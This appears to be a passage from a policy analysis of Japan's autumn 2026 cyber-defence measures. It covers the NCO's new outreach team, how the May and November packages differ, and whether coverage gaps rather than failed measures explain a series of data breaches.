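The Outreach Team was the first of the new units known to have started work. Furukawa announced it on 27 November, three weeks after the package. It has dozens of NCO officials, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Launches Unit to Advise Firms on Cyber Threats* (2026). They draw on intelligence from private organisations and friendly governments. They contact companies that attackers have hit or seem likely to hit, and urge them to check whether they can deal with vulnerabilities in their systems.

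GMO's investigation suggests how this could work. An investigator who gets access to an attack server may find a list of targets, including companies the attackers have not yet broken into. The team could call those companies within hours and tell them which tool to look for. A general alert goes to many companies at once and gives none of them a particular reason to think it will be attacked next.

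The method depends on finding the servers in time and on having someone at the company who can act. A small online shop warned on a Friday may have to wait until Monday for its contractor to change the website. Judging by its launch announcement, the team can only urge a company to act. Attackers have also impersonated defenders, so a careful manager might distrust an unexpected call from a government security team. The NCO therefore needs to give companies an easy way to check who is calling.

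A few dozen officials also cannot advise every business in Japan that holds customer data. It would be sensible to start with suppliers such as Arara or IDC Frontier, since protecting one of them protects hundreds of its customers. At the beginning of December the team had existed for only a few days, so it was too early to judge it.

### How the two packages differ

In May the government mostly told organisations what to do, through alerts and training, but it did not promise to send anyone to help a company under attack. In November it added people to help during an attack and officials to approach likely targets without waiting for a report.

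In October, Takaichi told ministers to collect information quickly from victims in all the industries they oversee, not only core and critical infrastructure. The NCO was to analyse the information and publish separate advice for executives, specialists and the public. Security and cloud companies were to join the government's cyber council, which could give officials an early view of attacks on many customers at once.

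Takaichi also asked for a study of whether the NCO could detect and analyse suspicious traffic to private companies, as it already does for government bodies. This would go well beyond advice and might reveal a campaign that no single victim could recognise, but the government would have to decide how much of a company's traffic officials could see and whether the company had to agree. For now, the active cyber defence law does not require retailers to report attacks, and ministries depend on their cooperation.

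The emergency package repeats much of the spring one, including AI-based searches for flaws, checks of government systems and cooperation with foreign AI companies. The Top Gun team, which the government planned to set up by the end of November, puts the searches for flaws into a more practical form. Besides running its own simulated attacks, the team is to train testers at private security firms and give them tools and AI systems to practise on. This is a better use of a few experts than having them test companies one by one.

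### Did the May measures fail?

The breaches came only months after Project YATA-Shield, but they do not show that the project failed, because most of the companies in the table were never part of it. Karaoke, car sharing, second-hand books and cosmetics are not critical infrastructure, and companies in these businesses did not receive the operators' alert as members of a protected sector. The two railways account for less than 6% of the listed records, or about one in seven excluding Arara's very large total.

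This does not show that the measures worked where they applied. GMO found that attackers were mainly looking for businesses with online customers, and such attackers would have chosen shops over waterworks regardless of what the government did in May. A fair test would compare similar companies that did and did not follow the alert, but the government has not published the data needed to do this.

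Some victims were covered: Daiwa Securities as a financial firm, Ibaraki Prefecture as a local government, and JR East and JR Kyushu as railways. Three of these four were affected through IDC Frontier. The May alert had told operators to check how well their contractors protected themselves and to control them through contracts and audits. Outsiders cannot tell whether the four failed to do this thoroughly or did so and it was not enough, and the answer may differ between them. The reported damage at the railways affected customer accounts, not train operations.

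The Digital Agency's case is the hardest to excuse. In the May alert, the government had told public bodies to review their patching, yet the September attackers got in through a flaw the agency already knew about. The government had set the right task and had direct authority over the people responsible, but it did not get the work done in time.

Over the autumn as a whole, the gap in coverage explains more of the damage than any failure of the May measures. The government had chosen to leave that gap by starting with electricity, hospitals and banks. This made sense because a failure in those sectors can endanger lives or stop payments. But nothing in the April tests of Mythos suggested that attackers would limit themselves to those sectors, and a shop with seven million customer records was already an obvious target before the model was known.
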